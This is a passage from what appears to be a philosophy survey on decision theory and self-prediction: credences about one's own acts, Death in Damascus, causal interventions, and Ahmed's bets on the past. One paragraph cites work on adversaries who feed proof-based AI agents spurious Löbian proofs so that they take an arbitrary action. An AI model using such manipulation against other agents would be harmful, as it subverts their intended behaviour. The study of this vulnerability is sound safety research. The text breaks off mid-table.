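Spohn had a simpler argument for the same conclusion. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so assigning probabilities to acts is pointless. Rabinowicz replies that if act credences do no harm, Ted has no reason to discard the one he had before the match, because nothing he learns by starting to deliberate undermines his evidence for it. He also thinks act credences can be useful, because an agent with many options can save time by paying less attention to an unattractive one that she is unlikely to choose.

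Joyce agrees that an agent's credences about her own acts don't justify her choices, but he thinks they are needed to explain those choices. On his account, an agent who regards an act as under her control is confident that she will do it if she decides to. She makes up her mind by becoming more confident that she will make one decision and less confident that she will make the others.

### Credences that disappear during deliberation

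In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues that the no-credence claim has strange results. Suppose that at noon you are 50 per cent confident that you will choose red wine with dinner. If the claim is right, your credence vanishes when you start to deliberate at seven o'clock, and a new one appears when you decide. On the standard Bayesian view, credences change only in response to evidence, and you haven't received any.

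He also imagines someone who has a lot of evidence about a person facing a decision and forms credences about what that person will choose. She then discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if this discovery wiped out her credences. More generally, an agent usually knows more about her own choice than onlookers do, so it would be puzzling if they could predict it and she couldn't.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler is guilty. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she hasn't reached a new credence yet. The local constable, who doesn't know about the new evidence, has a credence all afternoon, while Marple lacks one because she knows more than he does.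 If deliberating is also a way of updating one's beliefs, Ted's missing credence is no stranger than hers.

The comparison isn't perfect, since Marple has new evidence to consider and Ted needn't have any. Liu and Price therefore add an explanation specific to thinking about oneself, which they take from Richard Moran's work on "transparency". Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally looks out of the window. She answers the question about her own mind by answering a question about the weather. Similarly, an agent who wonders what she is about to do normally answers by considering what she has most reason to do.

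Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. Once he is deciding about the toast, asking himself what he expects to order only leads him back to deciding. His phone might have enough data about his habits to predict his order while he decides, but Liu and Price would not count its prediction as his credence, because he is the one responsible for the decision. They grant that someone could define "agent" broadly enough to include the phone, which would make the claim false.

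Their version of the no-credence claim is narrower than Spohn's. It rules out predictions that an agent bases on evidence about herself at the moment of choosing, but allows credences that result from earlier, tentative deliberation. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova similarly describes the dispute as being about which evidence a deliberating agent may rationally consider.

On Liu and Price's reading, Joyce and Levi disagree less than they think. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, because such beliefs make themselves true. If Ted becomes convinced that he has decided to stay on the sofa, this conviction is part of what makes him stay, so he can ignore his record of going to the fridge. Liu and Price argue that Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, whereas Ramsey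 and Levi don't, and that all three agree that past evidence doesn't bind a deliberating agent.

This may settle what to call an act credence, but it leaves open how an agent should use one. Joyce wrote in 2002 that it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". Liu and Price explain that such reasoning is backwards, because the agent's reasons are supposed to settle what she will do. Yet an agent's inclination can also be evidence about her circumstances, and an agent who follows CDT can't ignore that evidence.

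### Death in Damascus

The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978. A traveller learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the predicted city. If the traveller supposes that he will choose a particular city, he is 90 per cent confident that Death predicted it. Nothing he does now can change the prediction. He values surviving at 10 and dying at 0.

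Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which equals 0.1 + 0.8x. He survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, and in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, so on CDT the two options have these values:

- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 9 − 8x
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x

| Credence in going to Aleppo (x) | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
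|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the better staying in Damascus looks. The two options are equally good only when x is 0.5. On EDT, by contrast, x makes no difference. Whichever city he supposes he chooses, he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving on that supposition, so each option is worth 1.

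If the traveller has no act credence, CDT can't rank his options. He can't avoid the problem by starting from a credence about where Death is, because that credence would determine x, just as the Newcomb player's credence about the box determines her credence about her choice. So a causal decision theorist has to reject the no-credence claim or agree with Levi that this isn't a genuine decision problem.

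The no-use claim also needs a qualification. The traveller is using the likelihood of his going to Aleppo as evidence about where Death is, not as a reason to go there. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that information about one's likely acts is relevant whenever it bears on what the acts would cause, and says that causal decision theorists often speak as if it were always irrelevant. Fusco (2023) also relies on CDT's use of such information to answer a challenge from the philosopher Adam Elga.

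A prediction that changes the choice it is about may never be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever he is told he will do, no prediction he hears can be correct. The traveller is less contrary, since his own predictions stop pushing him towards the other city when x reaches 0.5.

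### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms used this kind of feedback in his 1990 theory of deliberation. An agent starts with some act credences, calculates how good each option is, and becomes more confident that she will choose the options that look better. Her new act credences may change her beliefs about the world, so she calculates again. She continues until further calculation changes nothing, at which point her act credences are in equilibrium.

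Joyce gives one possible rule for these revisions. The agent first calculates the average value of her options, weighted by her act credences, which is the value of her present state of indecision. She then multiplies her credence in each act by that act's value and divides by the average. This shifts credence from options below the average to options above it.

Suppose the traveller starts with x = 0.2. Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus is worth 2.6, so the average is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.56. His new credence in going to Aleppo is 0.2 × 7.4 / 3.56, or about 0.42. The next two steps bring it to about 0.48 and then 0.50. If he starts at 0.9 instead, his credence falls to about 0.66 and continues towards 0.5.

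This gives a practical reason for the no-certainty claim. If the traveller starts out certain that he will go to Aleppo, the rule leaves his credence at 1, even though Damascus then looks nine times as good. An agent can change her mind in this way only if she has some doubt about what she will do. She can still be certain by the end of deliberation, and a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem becomes ever more confident that she will take both boxes.

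Followers of EDT can deliberate like this too. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that doing so would lead an EDT follower to take both boxes. They reasoned that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever information her choice could give her about the prediction, so her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Skyrms thought this could fail. Suppose the choice provides less and less evidence about the box as the player nears certainty about what she will choose. While she is undecided, it provides a lot, so one-boxing looks better and she leans towards it, which weakens the evidence. With the usual payoffs, the two options are equally good once taking one box raises the probability of the million by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her deliberation can stop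 there, before she reaches two-boxing. Huttegger drops one of this model's assumptions and finds that EDT and CDT agree more often than Skyrms thought. He expects conflicts to remain only where agents doubt that they are fully effective.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) also thinks that rational deliberation can end with credence divided between several acts, and he connects this with regret. If the traveller sets out for Aleppo when x is 0.2, he can foresee that he will soon be convinced he is going there and will wish he had stayed. Joyce reports that Arntzenius relates avoiding such regret to the principle that the value an agent gives an act now should be the average of the values she expects to give it after learning more.

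The traveller satisfies this principle even at x = 0.2. He thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of ending up valuing Aleppo at 1 and an 80 per cent chance of valuing it at 9. The weighted average is 7.4, which is its current value to him. A ban on foreseeable regret is therefore stricter than the principle. Equilibrium does not rule out regret either, because if he picks a city at x = 0.5 and becomes sure that he is going there, the other will again look better.

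On Joyce's own account, an agent should at any moment evaluate her options with her current credences. But she should act on the result only if she has considered all her evidence about what the acts would cause and the result is compatible with her being confident that she will do what is best. If the traveller evaluates his options at x = 0.2, he learns that he prefers Aleppo. That makes him more likely to go there, so he has to think again.

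Joyce uses this account to defend CDT against an example by Andy Egan. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because the king will have her tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people in her position have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. People without the lesion never miss. The lesion also gives most people who have it the nerve to shoot, and 70 per cent of them do, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. At first, the expected value of shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But if she shoots, the probability that she has the lesion is 75 per cent. Egan thinks that CDT tells her to shoot and that shooting would be irrational.

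Joyce replies that the initial value of 4 depends on her being unlikely to shoot. When she notices that she is inclined to shoot, she should become more confident that she has the lesion. She will reach equilibrium when that credence is 0.5 and both options are worth 0, and she may then do either. This only partly answers Egan, since CDT no longer requires her to shoot but still permits it.

The assassin's equilibrium act credence depends on how she thinks the lesion is related to her choice. Joyce describes two methods of updating. On the "free" method, she holds fixed what her act would indicate about the lesion and ends up with a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot. This requires her to believe that she is more likely to shoot than other people are, with or without the lesion. The calculation for the traveller also used this method, because it held fixed the 90 per cent reliability of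 Death's prediction given either choice.

On the "constrained" method, she holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, and ends up with a credence of 0.4. She accepts that these statistics apply to her, however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce associates the free method with the view that free choices escape their causes, and the constrained method with compatibilism. He leans towards the constrained method, but says he has no principled argument for excluding the free method.

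## How a decision model represents the agent's own choice

The story of the traveller in Damascus specifies his two options. In other cases, someone has to work out what the options are, and the expected utility formula doesn't help, because it assigns a value to every proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses the example of someone having found a cure for cancer two weeks ago. This has a very high expected utility, but it isn't something anyone ought to bring about now, because nobody can. A decision model therefore needs a narrower set of propositions for the agent to choose between, and how they describe her choice affects what the model recommends.

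### Acts, decisions and virtual propositions

The simplest proposal is that an agent's options are the bodily acts she is able to perform. Hedden tests this on Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting across has a utility of 10, turning back 0 and being swept away −100, and that she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of getting across. If "Jane fords the creek" is an option, its expected utility is 10, because she gets across in every world where she fords the creek, so the calculation leaves out the risk of being swept away. If the option is instead "Jane decides to ford the creek", its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, so she should turn back.

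Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. A twin of Jane might share all her beliefs and desires but be unable to ford her own creek. It would be strange if rationality required Jane to ford and her twin to turn back, since neither can tell which of the two she is. Bodily acts can't meet all these requirements, because what an agent's body can do varies independently of what she thinks.

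Hedden's solution is that an agent's options at a given time are the decisions she can make then. He argues that her beliefs and desires determine which decisions she can make. On Michael Bratman's view, for example, an agent can make any decision except one she believes would be ineffective.

An agent's present options also limit what the agent treats as open. Hedden discusses a professor who has been invited to write an article. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it, which is what he expects to happen if he accepts. On Hedden's account, the professor ought to decide to decline. Writing the article later isn't among his present options, so he has to predict whether he would write it, much as he would predict someone else's behaviour.

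Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that modelling an agent's options as decisions rather than acts is on the right track, but that decisions raise some of the same problems. People can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to make a given decision. Ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who controls his aim by choosing among thousands of slightly different ways of tensing his joints. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits nearly all of them, and he couldn't say exactly which one he chose.

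Schwarz develops his alternative using the example of a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. The robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something, such as a glass wall, will stop it, so its choice is a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of moving left and a 20 per cent chance of staying in place. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the chances might change to 50 per cent each. The robot therefore needs to represent the command separately from any particular result, so that it can learn what tends to follow it.

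Schwarz gives each command, or for a person each inner "control state", its own tag in the agent's probability function. He calls these tags "virtual" propositions. A tag doesn't describe a movement, an intention or a brain event. When the agent chooses, she becomes certain of the tag, and a reliable mechanism produces the corresponding control state. Her other beliefs about the effects of her choice are probabilistic, and she can revise them with experience.

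Both accounts have trouble with an agent who cannot make one of the decisions on her list. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches someone's brain and intervenes if she is about to make a certain decision. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whom a demon is disrupting, and Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside too. But Schwarz is more worried about an agent who merely suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. If she does decide to turn left, there was no such demon, so on that supposition her credence in being struck down is zero, and the calculation leaves out the danger, just as it left out drowning for Jane. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, also takes options to be decisions in typical cases, but treats them as counterfactuals when the agent doubts her power to decide.

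### Decisions have causes too

Replacing acts with decisions deals with obstacles that come after the decision, such as fast water or a slippery floor, but not with predetermination, which comes before it. If the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature necessitate Ted's trip to the fridge, and he goes because he decides to, they also necessitate his decision. "Ted decides to stay on the sofa" is then as incompatible with that past and those laws as "Ted stays on the sofa".

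Schwarz defines a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. This definition is compatible with determinism because it requires no gap in the causes of the decision, and it applies equally to a robot whose behaviour an engineer could predict from its design and inputs. In this sense, Ted can decide to stay, because he would do so if he wanted the beer a little less. The definition explains why staying is one of his options, but it doesn't specify which versions of 1900 he should consider when he evaluates that option.

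Virtual propositions don't fully solve this problem. Schwarz makes these tags logically independent of all ordinary propositions, so a tag can't contradict any description of 1900. But he also says that tags must be probabilistically related to ordinary propositions, because otherwise the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. Suppose Ted is certain that one tag always goes with deciding to stay, and that a particular state of the world in 1900 would have made him decide to go. He should then have zero credence in that tag and that past together, even though the combination is logically possible.

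The philosopher Toby Solomon has objected that causal decision theorists can't simply ignore such combinations. Schwarz, by contrast, ends by suggesting that his model might vindicate the popular intuition that rational agents must treat their choices as "interventions", which ordinary physical laws don't govern. He leaves this open. "Intervention" has an exact meaning in the theory of causal graphs.

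### Deleting the causes of a choice

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a graph with three variables: a hidden state, the agent's action and what the agent receives as a result. The hidden state affects the other two, and the action also affects what the agent receives.

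In one of their examples, the hidden state is whether the agent has a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands her a kitten, and she has to decide whether to stroke it. Stroking it is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stroking the kitten is worth 10 and having the parasite is worth −100. Twenty per cent of people have the parasite. Of these, 80 per cent stroke the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If the agent applies these figures to herself, her credences are:

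| | Strokes the kitten | Doesn't stroke it |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| No parasite | 0.16 | 0.64 |

An intervention is a way of calculating what would happen if she stroked the kitten:

1. Draw the graph, with arrows from the parasite to the stroking, from the parasite to her wellbeing, and from the stroking to her wellbeing.
2. Delete the arrow from the parasite to the stroking. In the calculation, this means dropping the figures for how likely people with and without the parasite are to stroke the kitten.
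3. Set the stroking variable to "yes" by hand.
4. Compute the outcome using the remaining arrows and her original credence of 0.2 that she has the parasite.

Stroking the kitten has an expected utility of 0.2 × (10 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10. Setting the variable to "no" gives 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20, so she should stroke the kitten according to CDT.

EDT leaves the arrow in place. Half of the people who stroke the kitten have the parasite (0.16 out of 0.32), so stroking it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40. Only about 6 per cent of those who refrain have it (0.04 out of 0.68), so refraining is worth about −6. On EDT, she should leave the kitten alone.

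Now suppose the parasite makes everyone who has it stroke the kitten, and nobody else strokes it. The intervention still gives −10 and −20, because step 2 deletes the only part of the model that has changed. But 80 per cent of the weight in the calculation for stroking now falls on a case she is certain never happens, in which she strokes the kitten without having the parasite. The graph still assigns that case an outcome, because it specifies how wellbeing depends on every combination of parasite and stroking, including those that never occur.

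Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state, because the agent couldn't condition on an action with zero probability. They admit that the model therefore differs from reality, since they also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy.

### A belief or a rule of calculation

Deleting the arrow could be just a step in a calculation, or it could mean that the agent believes her choice has no causes. On the second reading, an agent who uses interventions has a false belief whenever her choice does have causes, and a determinist can't consistently use them.

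These readings differ in what she should believe after she has stroked the kitten. If she thought nothing had caused her choice, the choice would give her no evidence about the parasite, and her credence in being infected would stay at 0.2. But if she thinks the statistics apply to her, her credence should rise to 0.5, and she might sensibly see a doctor. CDT allows this, and only stops her from counting the bad news as a reason not to stroke the kitten. She can therefore keep the arrow in her model of the world and delete it only in the copy she uses to compare her options.

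In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) similarly describe an agent who deliberates by copying her model of the world, modeling herself doing a different action in each copy, and comparing the results. Their argument about physics depends on this copying, because quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states. They also note that this kind of deliberation is compatible with determinism.

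If the deletion is only a rule of calculation, it still needs a justification, and the graph doesn't provide one. The original dispute between CDT and EDT is about whether an act should change the agent's beliefs about things the act doesn't affect.

The rule also requires the agent's choice to be a single point in the graph. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a computer would contain a huge number of transistors, none of which is "the choice". They grant that ignoring this may be a "fine computational expedient", but doubt that it always identifies the best action. Suppose a computer might overheat, and some of its actions take more computation than others. The circuits that produce the choice also produce the heat. If the model sets the choice directly and leaves out the circuits, it may omit a risk of overheating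 that the computer should consider. Soares and Fallenstein think graphs might be able to represent such cases, but they don't think it is obvious yet how to do so.

### Intervening in every possible world

The kitten calculation uses probabilities, but interventions also work with a plain list of the worlds an agent considers possible. In *Thinking About Causation* (2020), Barbero, Schulz and colleagues call such a list, together with a set of causal laws, an epistemic causal model.

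Their example is Billie, who has a button in front of her. The sprinkler works if and only if she pushes the button and an electrical circuit is closed. She knows this, and she can see that nobody has pushed the button and that the sprinkler is off. She doesn't know whether the circuit is closed, so two worlds are possible for her. To work out what would happen if she pushed the button, the model makes the same intervention in both:

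| | Before the intervention | After setting the button to "pushed" |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit open | Not pushed, sprinkler off | Pushed, sprinkler off |
| Circuit closed | Not pushed, sprinkler off | Pushed, sprinkler on |

Afterwards there are still two worlds, and the sprinkler works in one of them. So Billie isn't sure that the sprinkler would work if she pushed the button. But she knows that if she pushed it and saw the sprinkler come on, she would know that the circuit was closed.

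The button has no causes in this example, so there are no arrows into it to delete. Suppose we add a cause, so that Billie's upbringing determines whether she pushes the button. She knows this but doesn't know which kind of upbringing she had. Before she acts, four worlds are possible for her, since either upbringing could go with an open or a closed circuit. If she conditions on pushing the button, she keeps only the two worlds with the upbringing that makes her push it. If she intervenes, she keeps all four pasts and sets the button to "pushed" in each. Two of the resulting worlds combine pushing the button with an upbringing that would have prevented it.

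These two worlds were not among the possibilities Billie started with. They obey the altered laws, in which the button no longer depends on her upbringing, but break the laws she believes in. Intervention therefore keeps every past the agent hasn't ruled out, even when this pairs an act with a past that excludes it. This is harmless here because Billie only cares about the sprinkler, and her upbringing affects it only through the button.

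Barbero and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal laws. Every world in the original model has to follow the same laws. They leave uncertainty about the laws for future research, so their framework can't yet represent an agent who wonders whether her upbringing determines her choices.

### A program that can prove what it will do

Billie doesn't know whether she will push the button. Writers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, have asked what happens when an agent can work out its own choice. Their usual example is a computer program with access to its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a deterministic program in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, and ask how the program could evaluate the others.

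Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, explains that an idealised machine can't know its own code if it also knows that everything it knows is true. He constructs a machine that does know its own code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. The problem below requires less self-knowledge, because the program only has to refer to its own code and prove things about it.

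In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the "five-and-ten problem", in which a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about how much money it gets. If it calculates expected utility by conditioning and already knows that it won't take the $5, it has to divide zero by zero. Suppose instead that it spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

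This looks safe, since the program really would get $10 by taking the $10. But with enough time to search, it always takes the $5. The reason is a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem: if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The program will eventually find the proof.
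2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It won't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. So if P is provable, it is true. The program can prove this, since it knows its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

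Nothing in the proof is false. "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, and the program doesn't take the $10 because it has proved that statement. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't correct the error, and neither does experience, because the program never takes the $10.

The problem also makes such programs vulnerable to manipulation. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem, and describes a program that fails because a malicious proof searcher gives it a valid but spurious proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) similarly argues that if an agent goes along with proofs about its own behaviour, an adversary could use Löb's theorem to make it take an arbitrary action. The agent could also do this to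 itself by thinking of the proof.

Löb's theorem is also one reason for building proof-based agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to obtain cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This result would also be lost if agents stopped using proofs about behaviour.

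### Proposed repairs

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. In one, the program could look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. This works in the simple case because it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But if the universe is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the spurious proof may come first.

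Another idea is to make the program slightly unsure of what it will do, perhaps because its hardware could fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it expects the many other bad consequences of being damaged, so it goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake. Its act credences satisfy the no-certainty claim, but it evaluates the right-hand path using worlds in which it is damaged, and those are the wrong worlds to use.

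The program could instead try every action now and then, a method called epsilon-exploration. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each action leads to. It must not be able to predict when it will explore. One way to ensure this is to make it do something else whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

An action's effects can depend on whether it is predictable. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random, one-off theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or wouldn't think it worth punishing. But if the agent concludes that stealing is profitable and starts doing it regularly, the interviewer will see that the agent is untrustworthy.

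*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* reports a repair in which the agent must be willing to defy any proof that it will take a given action. If the agent would respond to such a proof by doing something else, a sound system can't contain that proof. The program thus implements the no-certainty claim, keeping its options open by making its own choice unprovable to itself. As the case of the two paths shows, its estimates of what each option leads to may still be unreasonable.

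*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a further repair, which a commenter describes as basically an intervention on a causal graph. Setting the program's output to "$10" by hand, whatever its code would produce, gives the right answer, $10. The commenter agrees that this works for the five-and-ten problem but warns that it may fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

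Soares and Fallenstein show how interventions can go wrong when two identical deterministic programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An intervention on one program's action leaves the other's unchanged, so if p is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is, but the calculation includes outcomes where the two programs act differently, which is impossible because they are identical and deterministic.

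Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to vary the output of the algorithm that the two agents share, so that both agents' actions change together. Functional decision theory develops this idea. They concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what else should change when we suppose that an algorithm returns something other than what it actually returns.

The five-and-ten problem is easy from the outside, because we can swap in a program that takes the $10 and see that it does better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the universe into an agent and a gap where the agent goes, and that the program can't observe this division from the inside. People seem to manage without it. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is odd but harmless, because it concerns the option she is right to reject,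 whereas the program's absurd prediction concerns the $10, the better option.

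## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

When Billie considered what would happen if she pushed the button, some of the worlds in her calculation paired the push with an upbringing that would have prevented it. These worlds caused no problem because she had no stake in her upbringing. Arif Ahmed devised two decision problems in which the agent does have a stake in the past or the laws of nature, and he argues that CDT gives the wrong answer in both.

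### The bet on the past

Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes Suzie, whose friend offers her a choice between two bets on the same proposition, P. She takes one bet by raising her arm and the other by leaving it down. In Kment's version, P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature of the actual world, necessitates that she doesn't raise her arm. If she raises it, she stakes $1 at odds of 10 to 1. If she leaves it down, she stakes $10 at odds of 1 to 10. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

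| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | 10 (cannot happen) | −1 |
| Leaves it down | 1 | −10 (cannot happen) |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true and that she has no influence on the past or the laws. She can therefore rule out two of the four cells. If she raises her arm, yesterday's state and the laws can't have necessitated her leaving it down, so P is false and she doesn't win the $10. This would hold even if determinism were false. If she leaves her arm down, determinism implies that yesterday's state and the laws necessitated this, so P is true and she doesn't lose the $10.

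Raising her arm is therefore certain to lose her $1, and leaving it down is certain to win her $1. On EDT, the options are worth −1 and 1 respectively, so she should leave her arm down. Kment agrees, and compares raising the arm to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

On CDT, the calculation is different. Let p be Suzie's credence in P. Because she can't influence P, p is the same whichever option she supposes:

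- Raising her arm: p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1
- Leaving it down: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

The value of raising her arm is 9 higher than that of leaving it down, whatever p is. If p is 0.5, for example, raising her arm has a value of 4.5 (5 from the chance of winning $10 and −0.5 from the chance of losing $1), and leaving it down has a value of −4.5 (0.5 from the chance of winning $1 and −5 from the chance of losing $10). But winning $10 and losing $10 cannot happen. Without their contributions, raising her arm would have a value of −0.5 and leaving it down would have the higher value, 0.5.

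These cells get their weight from the way CDT usually interprets "if I raised my arm". Ahmed uses David Lewis's account of non-backtracking counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if the agent acted otherwise with the past held fixed. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon doesn't press a button on his washing machine. The closest worlds in which he does press it are exactly like the actual world until shortly beforehand. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that didn't actually fire, and afterwards events follow the actual laws again.

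Suppose that Suzie leaves her arm down, so that P is true. In the closest world where she raises it, yesterday was just as it actually was. P concerns only yesterday's state and what the *actual* laws necessitate, so P is true in that world too, and she wins $10 there. That world is metaphysically possible if the laws of nature could have been different. But Suzie is certain that it isn't the actual world, because her arm goes up there in violation of the actual laws. In Ahmed's own version, P describes the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, well before any such violation.

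Since P is true if and only if Suzie leaves her arm down, p is also her act credence for leaving it down. A similar link between act credence and the facts brought the deliberation of the traveller in Damascus to a balance. Suzie's deliberation reaches no balance, because raising her arm looks better at every value of p. She becomes more and more confident that she will raise it, so p falls towards 0, and the value of raising it approaches −1 while the value of leaving it down approaches −10. She ends up sure that she will lose a dollar, and consoles herself that she would have lost ten by leaving her arm down. Yet she knows that nobody who leaves her arm down in this situation loses.

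### Ahmed's argument against CDT

Ahmed's argument has three premises:

1. If CDT is true, it ranks Suzie's options correctly.
2. CDT ranks raising her arm above leaving it down.
3. Leaving her arm down is the better choice.
4. So CDT is false.

The first premise depends on "soft determinism", the view that Suzie acts freely even though the past and the laws determine what she does. Ahmed reasons that if she is free to do either act, there is some point in her deliberating, and a theory of rational choice ought to apply to her.

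The second premise follows from the calculation above, and Ahmed thinks it holds for any theory worth calling causal. Suzie can't affect which column of the table she is in, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each column. The same dominance argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed considers the third premise too obvious to need much argument, but he supports it in two ways. A bookmaker who knew that Suzie followed CDT could offer her these bets repeatedly and take a dollar from her each time. He also shows that Suzie is in effect betting on whether the laws of nature will hold for the next five minutes. When a causal decision theorist evaluates raising the arm, she considers only the closest worlds where Suzie raises it. If Suzie actually raises her arm, the closest such world is the actual one, where the laws hold and she loses $1. If she actually leaves it down,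 the closest worlds where she raises it contain a small miracle, and she wins $10 there. The same reasoning applies to leaving the arm down, so Ahmed can relabel the columns:

| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | −1 | 10 |
| Leaves it down | 1 | −10 |

Suzie is certain that the laws will hold. If she raises her arm, she is betting against something she is certain of, when she could have bet on it.

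Ahmed uses a tennis analogy to explain where CDT goes wrong. An oracle reveals that Roger Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Someone betting on their next clay-court match should ignore the 95 per cent, because it covers a broader and less relevant set of matches. Ahmed thinks a causal decision theorist makes the same mistake when she compares Suzie's options across a neighbourhood of worlds, most of which are certainly not actual.

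### The bet on a law

Ahmed published his second case in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present it as a decision about a scientific paper. A scientist has strong evidence that a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. In her conclusion she must either endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right:

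| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses L | 1 | 0 |
| Denies L | 0 | 1 |

If her credence in L is 0.95, the natural calculation gives 0.95 for endorsing L and 0.05 for denying it. All four cells are possible here, since she might endorse or deny L whether it is true or false. The problem arises when we ask what *would* happen if she endorsed or denied it.

L is deterministic, so any two worlds that both obey L and are in the same state at one time are in the same state at all times. Given yesterday's state, therefore, at most one of her two acts is compatible with L. On Lewis's account, the closest world where she endorses L and the closest world where she denies it have the same yesterday. They differ in what she does, so L can't be true in both. Her results then depend as follows on what the actual world is like:

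| The actual world | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 1 | 1, because L would be false |
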